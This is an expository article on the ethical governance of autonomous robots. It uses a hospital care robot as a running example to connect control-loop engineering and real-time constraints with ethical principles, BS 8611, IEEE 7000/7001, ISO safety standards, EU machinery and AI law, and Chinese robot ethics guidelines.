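# Ethical governance of autonomous robots: transparency, accountability and human-centred design in real-time control

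## Autonomous robots, control loops and the meaning of ethical governance

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts physically without a person commanding each step. Examples include driverless cars, drones and the assistive machines that fetch and carry in hospitals and care homes. These robots move among people and can hurt them, so engineers, lawyers, philosophers and standards bodies have tried to work out how they should behave and who should answer for them when something goes wrong. This effort is usually called ethical governance. Its requirements must eventually shape the robot's control loop, the repeated cycle in which the robot reads its sensors, computes a command and drives its motors.

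Some robots already do work close to that of a care robot carrying a cup of water to a patient. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), Schulze and colleagues reported in 2025 on a wheeled robot with a seven-jointed arm that ran a transport and messaging service in an elderly-care facility and a university office building. The robot passed through closed doors and rode lifts. It completed 88.6% of 79 runs at one site and 80.0% of 40 runs at the other.

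### From a request to a motor torque

To turn a request such as "take the patient in room 12 some water" into motor commands, engineers usually split a robot's software into layers that run at different speeds. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes how this design developed. Until about 1985, most researchers built robots that sensed the world, made a complete plan and then carried it out. Planning took so long that the world could change in the meantime, and one unexpected outcome could disrupt every later step. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome" because someone had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop. Rodney Brooks and his followers dropped plans altogether and connected sensors almost directly to motors. Their robots moved fast, but the designs became hard to extend. Around 1990, at least three groups independently combined the two approaches,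 with a slow planner at the top, a fast controller at the bottom and a sequencer connecting them. Engineers usually add a motion planner if the robot has an arm.

In the top layer, the care robot's task planner receives the request, a map of the ward and any stored locations of cups and patients. It returns an ordered list of steps: go to the kitchen, pick up a full cup, go to room 12, hand it over. Planning can take seconds. Gat puts no time limit on this layer, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before the planner finishes.

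The sequencer then chooses a behaviour, typically within tenths of a second. It receives the current step and signals from the layer below about what has succeeded or failed, and it passes down the name of a behaviour and some settings, such as "follow the corridor wall at this distance" or "hold out the cup at this height". It keeps a record of what has happened so far, but it should not do lengthy searches. Gat also wants the code below it to "fail cognizantly", which means detecting its own failures, because nobody can write robot software that never fails. If the gripper closes on nothing, the sequencer gets a failure signal and can try again or call a nurse.

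Next comes motion planning. The planner takes a target position for the robot's hand, a model of the arm and the known obstacles, and it returns a trajectory, which is a timed series of joint positions. The trajectory has to be smooth as well as free of collisions. Franka Robotics, which makes robot arms, computes the velocity of a joint from successive commanded positions:

velocity = (current position − previous position) / 0.001 s

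A jump of 0.01 radian (about half a degree) between two commands therefore requires a speed of 10 radians a second, or about one and a half turns a second. Franka's control software rejects commands that exceed its limits on velocity, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

Joint control is the lowest layer, and it runs about once a millisecond. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* lists what passes in each direction. The arm reports its joint positions, velocities and torques (turning forces), an estimate of any outside force acting on it, and signs of contact or collision. The user's program returns torques, positions or velocities. If it returns torques, the arm adds what it needs to cancel friction and gravity:

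τ_commanded = τ_desired + τ_friction + τ_gravity

The program has only about 0.3 milliseconds of each millisecond for its own calculations because network traffic and the arm's internal processing use the rest.

When the patient takes hold of the cup, this layer registers only a change in estimated outside force. The user sets a threshold above which the arm treats a force as a collision and raises an error. A patient's ordinary grip can trigger the error if the threshold is too low, but the arm can push harder against a person before it reacts if the threshold is too high. Franka Robotics warns that this monitoring meets no safety norm and is meant to help researchers test their algorithms. Whoever deploys such an arm on a ward therefore has to choose the threshold and provide protection by other means.

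A small robot called Alfred, which Gat programmed for a 1993 contest, shows how much a robot's behaviour depends on the information each layer gets. Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it, and it was the only entrant to finish the task. Its controller continuously ran one safety rule: back up after a forward collision, stop for an obstacle close ahead, slow down for one further off, and otherwise speed up gradually. When an obstacle was directly ahead, the controller had no information favouring left or right, so the sequencer chose the direction. Alfred could not detect coffeepots, so people told it when one was near. Likewise, a joint controller on a ward will keep holding a cup steady for a patient who has fallen asleep unless a higher layer detects the sleep and changes the command.

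### Deadlines and worst cases

Robotics engineers call a system real-time when it must deliver each result before a fixed deadline. Kay (2016), in *Introduction to Real-time Systems*, points out that this depends on a guaranteed schedule rather than speed, so a slow system can be real-time while a fast one may not be. In a hard real-time system, such as an aircraft autopilot, one missed deadline counts as a system failure. A soft real-time system, such as video playback, performs worse when results arrive late but keeps running. Kay also describes a middle category, firm real-time, in which the system discards late results as worthless but does not fail.

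One robot can contain all of these. A spoken reply to the patient can arrive half a second late and only seem awkward. Joint control is stricter, though the categories blur there too. If a torque command misses its one-millisecond slot, a Franka Robotics arm drops it and reuses the last torques it received, so a single late command misses a firm deadline. After 20 drops in a row, or 20 milliseconds, the arm stops, possibly while holding a full cup above the patient's chest.

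A developer who checks only the average delay in a robot's control loop can miss serious delays. *Understanding real-time programming* gives an example from ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for connecting the parts of a robot's software. In the example, a program balances a simulated pendulum with an update every millisecond, and the programmer wants no update to start more than 0.05 milliseconds late, which is 5% of that period. Over about a thousand updates, the average delay was 0.02 milliseconds, within the target, but the longest was 2.75 milliseconds, nearly three cycles. The likely cause was an ordinary Linux scheduler, the part of the operating system that decides which program runs next.

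The key figure is the worst-case execution time, the longest a piece of software can take to run, and it is hard to find. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues explain in *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem* that the common industrial method is to run the software many times and record the longest time observed. This generally underestimates the worst case because nobody can test every input and starting state. Modern processors make the worst case even harder to find. The same instruction can take far longer when its data is missing from the cache, the processor's small fast memory, yet a delay in one step does not always lengthen the whole task. On one Motorola chip, a cache miss made the whole task finish sooner because it kept the processor from starting on wrongly predicted instructions and then having to undo the work.

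A guarantee therefore needs an upper bound on running time, which analysts calculate from every path the program could take and a model of the hardware. The bound must never fall below the real worst case, but it should be close enough to be useful. This analysis works only if the program's loops and recursion are limited. A joint controller can meet that condition, but a planner that searches until it finds an answer may not, which helps explain why engineers keep planning out of the fastest layer.

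Bounding each program separately is still not enough, because information has to travel from a sensor through several programs to a motor. Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* that the default scheduler in ROS 2 versions released between 2020 and 2024 collects the jobs that are ready and finishes that batch before looking for new ones. If a message that the patient has moved arrives just after the scheduler has collected a batch, the job that handles it waits for everything in the batch, including lower-priority work. The robot can therefore react late even when each program is fast, which causes problems for the ethical requirements discussed later.

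### What ethical governance means

Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, define ethical governance as the "processes, procedures, cultures and values" meant to secure the highest standards of behaviour. They distinguish it from merely effective governance because it must also instil ethical behaviour in designers and the organisations that employ them. They expect a company that claims to practise it to publish a code of conduct, give staff a safe way to raise concerns, train everyone in ethics and involve outside stakeholders. The company should also assess the ethical risks of each new product by searching systematically for ethical harms and then taking measures to reduce them, and it should publish evidence of how it does all this. Finally, they require managers to sincerely value ethical governance,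 though they admit that this is hard to prove.

Much of the list concerns how organisations work rather than how robots are controlled. Winfield and Jirotka insist on it because "principles are not practice". By 2018, organisations had published many sets of principles, but Winfield and Jirotka found little evidence of good practice to match. Three demands that recur in such principles need definitions here.

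Transparency means honestly giving stakeholders information about why a robot acted as it did, in a form they can use. Suppose the care robot stops halfway down the corridor with the patient's water. A nurse needs a short message that a trolley is blocking the way. An accident investigator may need the sensor readings and the software's internal state from the seconds before the robot stopped. Explainability is the part of transparency accessible to non-experts, in this case the message to the nurse. Winfield and Jirotka also distinguish transparency of the product (the robot) from transparency of the process used to develop it.

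Accountability is the ability to establish what happened and why, and to hold an identifiable person or organisation answerable for it. If the robot spills hot tea on the patient, an investigator might find that a technician had raised the collision threshold to stop nuisance errors, or that the hospital had put the robot on a ward its maker had never tested it for. Winfield and Jirotka hold that an AI system cannot be responsible, so an inquiry has to identify the people or organisations that are.

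Human-centred design starts from the needs, limits and values of the people affected and tests the result with them. A team working this way might find that many patients grip the cup too weakly for the robot to detect, and change how it lets go. The team will also learn which decisions, such as what to drink, patients want to make themselves even if the robot could make them well. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), the philosopher James Moor describes a robot that is perfectly able to decide what a person should have for her next meal. He writes that she would probably still want to decide for herself, and with good reason.

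### Ethical engineers and ethical machines

So far the discussion has concerned people's conduct, but other researchers ask whether the robot itself could do some ethical reasoning. Moor supplied the vocabulary for this work in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. His first category is ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them. This includes any care robot. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are a cash machine that checks the customer's balance before paying out and an aircraft system that warns pilots when the ground is near. Alfred's rule about slowing down near obstacles also fits this category.

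An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many situations, work out what should be done and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A care robot of this kind might weigh a patient's refusal to drink against signs of dehydration, then decide to withdraw and alert a nurse. Moor reserves the term full ethical agent for beings with consciousness, intentionality and free will, such as normal adult humans. He thinks robot ethics can make progress without settling whether a machine could be one.

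Moor argues that engineers should aim higher on this scale than implicit agents, since robots will need more ethical capability as they gain autonomy. He concedes that computers' lack of common-sense knowledge is probably the most serious objection, though he was writing before large language models. Winfield and Jirotka are more cautious. They want every robot to be at least an implicit ethical agent, but they expect explicit ethical agents to need closer human oversight, because a machine that makes ethical choices can make wrong ones. In their view, giving a robot ethical rules adds to the duties of its makers and operators.

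The line between implicit and explicit ethical agents is less sharp than this dispute suggests. Moor allows that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A program with the rule "stop if the outside force exceeds the threshold" is plainly an implicit agent. If programmers add "withdraw the cup if the patient refuses", then an exception for patients at risk of dehydration, then a rule for patients too confused to refuse clearly, the program begins to look like an explicit agent, although no single line of code made it one.

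Someone has to write the rules, however simple or elaborate, in terms the robot can use. People who draft governance documents write about dignity and responsibility, but the joint controller receives angles and forces and has about a third of a millisecond to return seven torques. For the arm to respect a patient's refusal, an engineer must decide which words or movements count as refusing, which software layer must detect them, and how soon the arm must then draw back.

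## The principles proposed for robots and the standards and laws built on them

An engineer deciding what counts as a patient's refusal can draw on a good deal of published guidance, most of it written since 2009. Winfield and Jirotka describe it as a chain in which ethics leads to standards and standards lead to regulation. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) defines standards as "consensus-based agreed-upon ways of doing things". People first agree on a principle, for example that care robots must be safe. A standards body then turns the principle into requirements or procedures. Finally, a government may make compliance a condition of selling or operating the robot.

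Winfield and Jirotka admit that this simplifies matters. Most standards are voluntary, though a company may find them hard to avoid. No law requires anyone to use the Wi-Fi standard, but a networked product without it would sell badly. Governments can also write a standard into their purchasing contracts, which spreads it through a supply chain without new legislation. A public hospital could include one in its contracts for care robots.

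### From Asimov's laws to rules for people

The best-known principles for robots come from fiction. In Isaac Asimov's stories, which he began writing in the 1940s, a robot may not injure people or, by doing nothing, let them come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other rules. Asimov got his plots from robots that followed these rules logically and still did the wrong thing.

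In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) asked whether real robots could follow Asimov's laws. A robot that must never harm people has to recognise them reliably, but many robots of the time relied on cues, such as heat and motion, that worked only in restricted settings. A robot that must obey orders has to understand speech and gesture, which Murphy and Woods considered beyond the AI of 2009. Large language models have since made understanding speech much less difficult.

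Their main objection does not depend on the state of the technology. Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety, whereas the law treats a robot as a product. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods add that people make decisions knowing that others may demand an explanation and may punish them if it is inadequate. A robot would have to take part in that exchange before anyone could call it a moral agent. They therefore wrote three replacement laws:

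1. People may deploy a robot only if the whole system, including the humans who work with it, is as safe and ethical as the strictest laws and professional standards demand.
2. Robots must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and in keeping with the other two laws.

The rule about deployment came partly from frustration with robotics laboratories. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University team tried to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permissions, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas. Murphy and Woods wanted safety plans, checklists and onboard recorders to become routine. They also complained that many robots still had no standard response to a lost radio signal, although designers know that signals get lost.

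In a hospital, a rule that robots respond to people according to their roles is more useful than a rule of obedience. The care robot should withdraw the cup when the patient refuses it, but it should not open a medicine cupboard because a visitor asks. Murphy and Woods suggest that a robot could politely ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. The rule about handing over control allows transfers to the machine as well as to a person. In some aircraft, software overrides the pilot when there is very little time to react. Designers must decide beforehand when control should transfer and in which direction, because abrupt transfers have contributed to failures in other automated systems.

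A British group reached a similar view of responsibility the following year. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research, and its counterpart for the arts and humanities brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science in September 2010. The results appeared online in 2011 and in a journal as Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*. The group addressed its five rules to those who design, sell and use robots:

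1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should design them to deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
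5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

According to the commentary on these rules, a robot that watches a vulnerable person all day and sends the data to a hospital may help keep that person well, but this benefit has to be balanced against privacy and the right to refuse treatment. The group found the rule on deception the hardest to word. Its members accepted that a robot toy can comfort people who cannot keep a pet, but they worried that a manufacturer could claim the toy had needs and charge an attached owner to meet them. They proposed letting anyone who deals with a robot "lift the curtain" and find out what it is.

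For the rule on responsibility, the group preferred to treat robots like cars, for which Britain keeps a register of who is responsible, rather than like dogs, which have no such register. A register would give an injured person a starting point for finding out who was at fault, though it would not settle the question, since a designer and a user might share the blame.

Bryson (2017), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, defends the principles as policy that allows British law to cover robots immediately. She reads them partly as a design specification for robots sold as legal products, so they need not fit every imaginable robot. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, notes that if only humans can be responsible, replacing a person with a robot removes a responsible agent from the situation, a consequence that needs more analysis. A family can use a register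 to find out whom to contact after a patient becomes dehydrated, but the register does not replace the night nurse who would have noticed that the patient had stopped drinking and felt obliged to act.

### What the lists of principles share

An informal survey by Winfield found ten sets of principles for robots and AI published by December 2017, including Asimov's. Seven of them had appeared that year. The ten sets ranged in length from three rules to the 23 Asilomar Principles of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology. Computing societies in the United States and Japan and an international federation of trade unions also wrote lists.

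Winfield and Jirotka found a good deal of agreement among the ten lists. The common principles are that these systems should avoid harm, including bias and deception, respect human rights, dignity and privacy, and promote well-being. Systems should also be transparent and dependable, while their human designers or operators remain accountable. These principles are too general to determine, for example, how hard a care robot may press a cup against a patient's hand.

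For this reason Winfield and Jirotka directed their own proposals at organisations. The company practices described earlier, from a code of conduct to sincere commitment by managers, form their "five pillars" of ethical governance. An ombudsperson could hear employees' concerns in confidence. A company with an ethics board should publish the board's members and terms of reference, possibly in an annual transparency report with case studies of its risk assessments. They write that appointing an ethics manager is "not a bad idea" but is not enough.

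### BS 8611 and the robot teddy bear

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots that incorporates the EPSRC principles, in April 2016. Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, call it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), revised parts of the text to help users identify ethical risks. The standard is voluntary guidance for designers, managers, operators and others.

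BS 8611 extends ordinary safety engineering to ethical harm, which it defines as anything likely to damage people's psychological well-being, society or the environment. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of the harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The 2016 edition listed 20 hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. For each, it suggested how to reduce the risk and how to check that the measures work. An assessment team identifies the hazards, judges how acceptable each risk is, and decides what to change.

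Winfield and Winkle demonstrate the method on RoboTed, an imaginary toy teddy bear with cameras for eyes, motorised limbs and an internet connection to a chatbot. It recognises its owner, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. Its child-minder mode lets parents watch, listen and speak through it from elsewhere. Winfield and Winkle identify 13 hazards and rate four as high, eight as medium and one as low.

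Some of the remedies are simple. An adult might trip over the bear as it crawls, so it should make a crawling sound. A child might play with the bear obsessively and neglect her family, so the designers should explore having it announce that it needs to sleep. She might also come to believe that the bear has feelings for her, so its chatbot should avoid phrases such as "I like you".

The child-minder mode causes more problems. A child who cannot tell which mode the bear is in may confide in it without realising that her parents are listening. She may also tell it something she is too embarrassed to tell her parents directly, hoping they are listening when they are not. The remedy is to make the mode obvious, for instance by using the parents' voices in child-minder mode and the synthetic voice only when the bear acts by itself. Parents might also come to rely on the bear to look after their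 child, a risk Winfield and Winkle consider so serious that they suggest removing the function altogether. Ward staff could similarly come to rely on a care robot if they assume that a patient has drunk the water it delivered.

Another high-rated hazard is the lack of a data log, which would make it hard to investigate how the bear had hurt a child. But a log of a child's conversations is also a privacy risk, so Winfield and Winkle propose a secure recorder, or ethical black box, that stores only the last few hours of data inside the toy.

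The exercise shows how an assessment can change a design, but nobody built the bear or tested the remedies on children. The ratings are also coarse. A battery that might catch fire and a toy that might end up in landfill are both rated "medium". Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the process is subjective and that no agreed measures exist for hazards such as excessive trust. Some of their hazards, including the missing data log, were not in BS 8611. They advise teams to involve diverse potential users, bring in psychologists or social scientists, and repeat the assessment throughout the product's life.

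### IEEE 7000 and the route from values to requirements

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the standard IEEE 7000 in 2021. It starts with what people want from a robot, at an earlier stage than a risk assessment, which is used to identify what could go wrong with a robot already proposed. The standard came out of a global IEEE initiative whose 13 committees had identified over 100 ethical issues and recommendations by 2018. At that time, 14 working groups were drafting standards in response, including IEEE 7001 on transparency.

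A team using the standard first describes where and how people will use the system and who will be affected. It then asks those people, or their representatives, which values the system could support or damage. The standard draws on several ethical traditions for this step, so the team considers benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and duties. The team ranks the values, writes "ethical value requirements" for them, and translates these into system requirements. It records its reasoning so that someone can trace a line of the specification back to the value behind it.

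Patients using the care robot might value control over their own bodies. An ethical value requirement could then let a patient refuse a drink at any moment without giving a reason. Engineers could turn this into a system requirement that the arm withdraw within one second if the patient says no, turns away or pushes the cup. Nurses might put more weight on preventing dehydration, which could add a requirement to notify them of each refusal. An engineer who later finds the one-second limit inconvenient can see that it protects patients' control over their bodies.

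IEEE 7000 specifies a process and lets the people who carry it out choose the values. A team can follow it faithfully and still give patients' wishes too little weight, particularly if the hospital is the customer and few patients attend the workshops.

### Safety standards for service and industrial robots

Safety standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address fewer values but can be much more specific. ISO 13482 covers robots that work around people outside factories. The published edition, from 2014, deals with personal care robots. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards, reduce the risks through design and protective measures, and warn users about any remaining risks. It covers functions such as emergency stops, limits on speed and force, and avoidance of dangerous collisions.

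It also addresses wrong decisions by the robot. A maker can reduce the danger by making decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage a bad one can do. For example, a care robot might carry only lukewarm drinks in lidded cups, so that handing one over at the wrong moment cannot scald anyone.

A second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by June 2026. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use, whereas the first edition's title referred to personal care robots. Its requirements depend on the conditions of physical contact between robots and people. It excludes industrial and medical applications, so a robot that brings water to a patient may fall within its scope, while one that gives treatment may need to meet medical-device rules.

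The current edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, appeared in 2025 in two parts, one for the robot itself and one for the finished installation. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part on robots, treats a robot as an incomplete machine, since an arm's danger depends partly on its tool and surroundings. OEM Magazine, a trade publication, reported that the revision took nearly eight years and involved hundreds of experts. The revision states the functional safety requirements that the 2011 edition had left largely implied. These cover the reliability of the parts that must work to prevent injury. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and new classes of robot with matching tests, and it incorporates a separate specification on robots that share space with workers, including the rules on speed and separation that motion planners use.

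The boundary between the two families depends on who may be present. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an April 2026 working draft of rules common to both, describes an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Service robots may meet people of any age or ability, and a hospital cannot train every visitor the way a factory can train everyone who comes near a robot arm.

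*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Here too, most studies concentrated on physical safety, and fewer dealt with standards, cybersecurity or ethics. The review also found that work on key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

### The European Union's Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will make some of these demands compulsory for machines sold in the EU. It replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Its preamble mentions machines that learn new actions, become more autonomous and may soon work in unstructured places. Software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately, just as a physical guard would.

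The manufacturer must assess a machine's risks before selling it, including those from software updates already planned and any intended change in behaviour as the machine operates with varying levels of autonomy. Anyone who later alters the machine in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and thereby creates a risk that calls for significant new protective measures, must have the modified machine assessed again. This rule could apply to a hospital technician who raises a robot arm's collision threshold to stop nuisance errors.

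Manufacturers can usually do the conformity assessment themselves, checking that the machine meets the legal requirements. An independent body must take part for six higher-risk categories, according to a European Parliament summary. One of these is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This might include a learned system that decides whether a person is close enough for a robot arm to stop.

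The phrase "self-evolving" is difficult to apply. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition and argues that the term covers more than many technologists would assume. A robot that keeps learning on the ward clearly changes its own behaviour, but many robots use a neural network that the maker trained and then froze before sale. If the term covers only robots that keep learning, most current products would not need the stricter procedure. A company may need an outside assessor for a network that will never change in use if the term covers frozen networks too.

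Annex III of the Regulation contains the requirements that apply most directly to the control software. A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems of this kind must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. The records are meant for a national authority that makes a reasoned request to check compliance, and the clause does not give an injured patient a right to see them.

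Annex III also provides for supervision of autonomous mobile machines. According to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, which addresses makers of agricultural machinery, the machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The supervisor does not have to approve each movement.

Two further clauses go beyond physical injury. Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour should communicate its planned actions and the reasons for them to its operators in a way they can understand. Makers must also address the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause. Both requirements are binding, though they resemble ethical principles.

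### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as high-risk. Under its original text, a learned safety system in a robot could have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the change for machinery as a late amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

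High-risk requirements for AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them through a delegated act, a law it can adopt under powers granted by the main legislation. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) explains that the new rules must reflect the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. These include risk management, data quality control, technical documentation, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

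EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that until the delegated act arrives, robot makers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that their AI meets the machinery requirements. The Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in full during this period. A company preparing a robot for sale in early 2027 therefore knows the general requirements but not the final AI-specific ones.

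The AI Act still applies directly to other products, but from later dates. The European Parliament lists 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws. A robot that qualifies as a medical device could come under the 2028 date. The law that governs a hospital robot may therefore depend on whether its maker sells it to carry water or to deliver therapy.

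The AI Act also imposes duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 providers have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty could apply to a care robot's conversational software even if machinery law governs the software that stops its arm.

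### China's guidelines and planned standard

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for research and development on intelligent robots. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry easily recognised markers and should not imitate humans in ways that could cause mistaken identity. Developers should give people ways to intervene, take control and suspend or end an operation. Robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should not foster over-reliance or manipulate emotions.

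Li (2026), in *人形机器人需要全生命周期的严规管控*, an editorial in the business outlet Yicai, reports that under the guidelines, developers of highly autonomous robots should also set up dedicated human supervision. They should state which decisions the robot may make alone and at which points a person must confirm. The care robot's developer, for example, might let it choose its route but require a nurse's confirmation before it offers a drink to a patient who has trouble swallowing.

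Two days later the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the planned requirements. A robot would have to indicate continuously that it is a robot while switched on, obtain the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact and offer a single control that turns off its emotional mode. It would also have to encrypt biometric data, delete stored data within set periods and carry an identifying code that nobody can alter. The standard would bar makers from designing robots to induce emotional dependence.

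The public may comment on the plan to write the standard from 3 to 9 December, so these requirements could still change. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that the standard is one of nine mandatory standards planned for humanoids and that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. These companies know what a robot can do at reasonable cost, but they also have an interest in requirements that their current products already meet.

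### Whether voluntary principles change practice

Supporters of voluntary principles can cite their influence on later documents. The EPSRC rules began as a discussion among a small group in 2010 and became part of a British Standard in 2016. China's planned standard would require several things similar to those on the British list, including disclosure that a robot is a machine, protection against emotional exploitation and a way to trace the responsible party. The resemblance suggests that such demands can become law, though it does not prove that Chinese officials borrowed from the British list.

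Voluntary guidance can also arrive sooner than law. Designers have been able to use BS 8611 since 2016, whereas the Machinery Regulation will not apply until 2027 and still lacks its AI-specific requirements. A published commitment may also help employees. Winfield and Jirotka were encouraged by a 2018 letter in which Google employees asked their leaders to work with them on transparency and oversight.

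Critics object that a company can easily publish such principles and carry on as before. Winfield and Jirotka warn that ethical governance must not become a "smokescreen" for what an organisation really values, such as returns to shareholders. A company has the strongest commercial reason to ignore its principles when an assessment recommends giving up a feature that would sell. RoboTed is hypothetical, so removing its child-minder mode meant no lost sales.

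Principles have shaped standards, which can shape products when buyers or regulators require compliance. There is much less evidence that principles alone have led companies to change their robots. Companies could provide that evidence by publishing assessments that show which features they dropped or redesigned, as Winfield and Jirotka ask.

### Which requirements software can test

A requirement can be compulsory without being testable. The following table separates requirements that an engineer can check by running the robot from those that someone must interpret first.

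| Requirement | Where it appears | What an engineer can test | What people must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop function | Machinery Regulation; Chinese guidelines | Whether the robot reaches its safe state after a stop command, and how quickly | Which state is safe in each situation |
| Log of safety decisions | Machinery Regulation | Whether each decision leaves a readable record that lasts a year | Which decisions count as safety-related |
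| Robot identity notice | Planned Chinese standard | Whether the notice stays on while the robot is on | Whether the people nearby can understand it |
| Consent to intimate contact | Planned Chinese standard | Whether the robot waits for confirmation | What counts as intimate, and who is able to consent |
| No undue emotional dependence | Chinese guidelines and planned standard | Only substitutes, such as time spent with the robot | When attachment becomes harmful |
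| Respect for dignity | Many lists of principles | Nothing until someone defines it for the setting | What patients in this setting find degrading |

Even the stop function needs some interpretation. Stopping the arm may be safe when it is holding nothing, but an arm stopped with a full cup above a patient's chest is still a hazard. A designer has to specify a safe state for each task before a tester can check whether the robot reaches it in time.

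At the other end of the table, engineers can test only substitutes for what they care about. RoboTed's designers could verify that the bear announces its bedtime after an hour and never tells a child that it likes her. The bear could pass both checks while the child grew more attached to a toy that recognises her face, turns towards her and responds to her hugs. A lonely patient might spend three hours a day talking to a care robot and be better off for it. A limit on hours would treat that patient the same as a harmfully dependent one, so the designers would need to learn from patients, families and clinicians how to tell them apart.

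## Transparency: what a robot must be able to show, and to whom

The standard IEEE 7001-2021 makes transparency testable by listing features that a robot either has or lacks. Without such a list, transparency can seem as hard to test as dignity, because it is not a physical quantity like energy consumption and because a patient, a nurse and an accident investigator need different information from the same robot. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft that became the standard.

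### Five groups, each with its own scale

The draft covers five groups: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). Each level describes a property of the robot, its documents or its maker's procedures, and an assessor decides only whether that property is demonstrably present.

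The drafters set level 1 at what a well-designed robot of the time would already offer, or could easily offer. They made the higher levels harder on purpose, and some needed techniques that researchers were still developing. For robots, the levels for two of the groups are roughly as follows:

| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder that can replay the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
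| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in an existing open or industry format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

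The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 must also meet levels 1 to 3. For users, a designer may supply the simulation instead of the manual, because those levels are not cumulative.

A patient can use the "why" function to find out what made the care robot stop. She can use the other question function to ask what the robot would do if she fell, so that if she wrongly believes it would lift her, she finds out before she needs help. For an investigator, level 3 might show that the robot decided to withdraw the cup, and level 4 that it did so because it classified a turn of the head as a refusal. Level 4 requires access to parts of the control software that a robot's programming interface does not normally expose.

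The lowest level of the public's scale requires that people be unlikely to mistake the robot for anything but a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers first receive documents on how the maker tested the robot, and at higher levels they may also receive simulations, source code and details of training data. The levels for lawyers concern the company, including its quality management and ethical risk assessments.

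A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues accept this but call a bare claim of compliance misleading. They want a statement of the level reached for each group, with the evidence.

### The specification for a hospital cleaning robot

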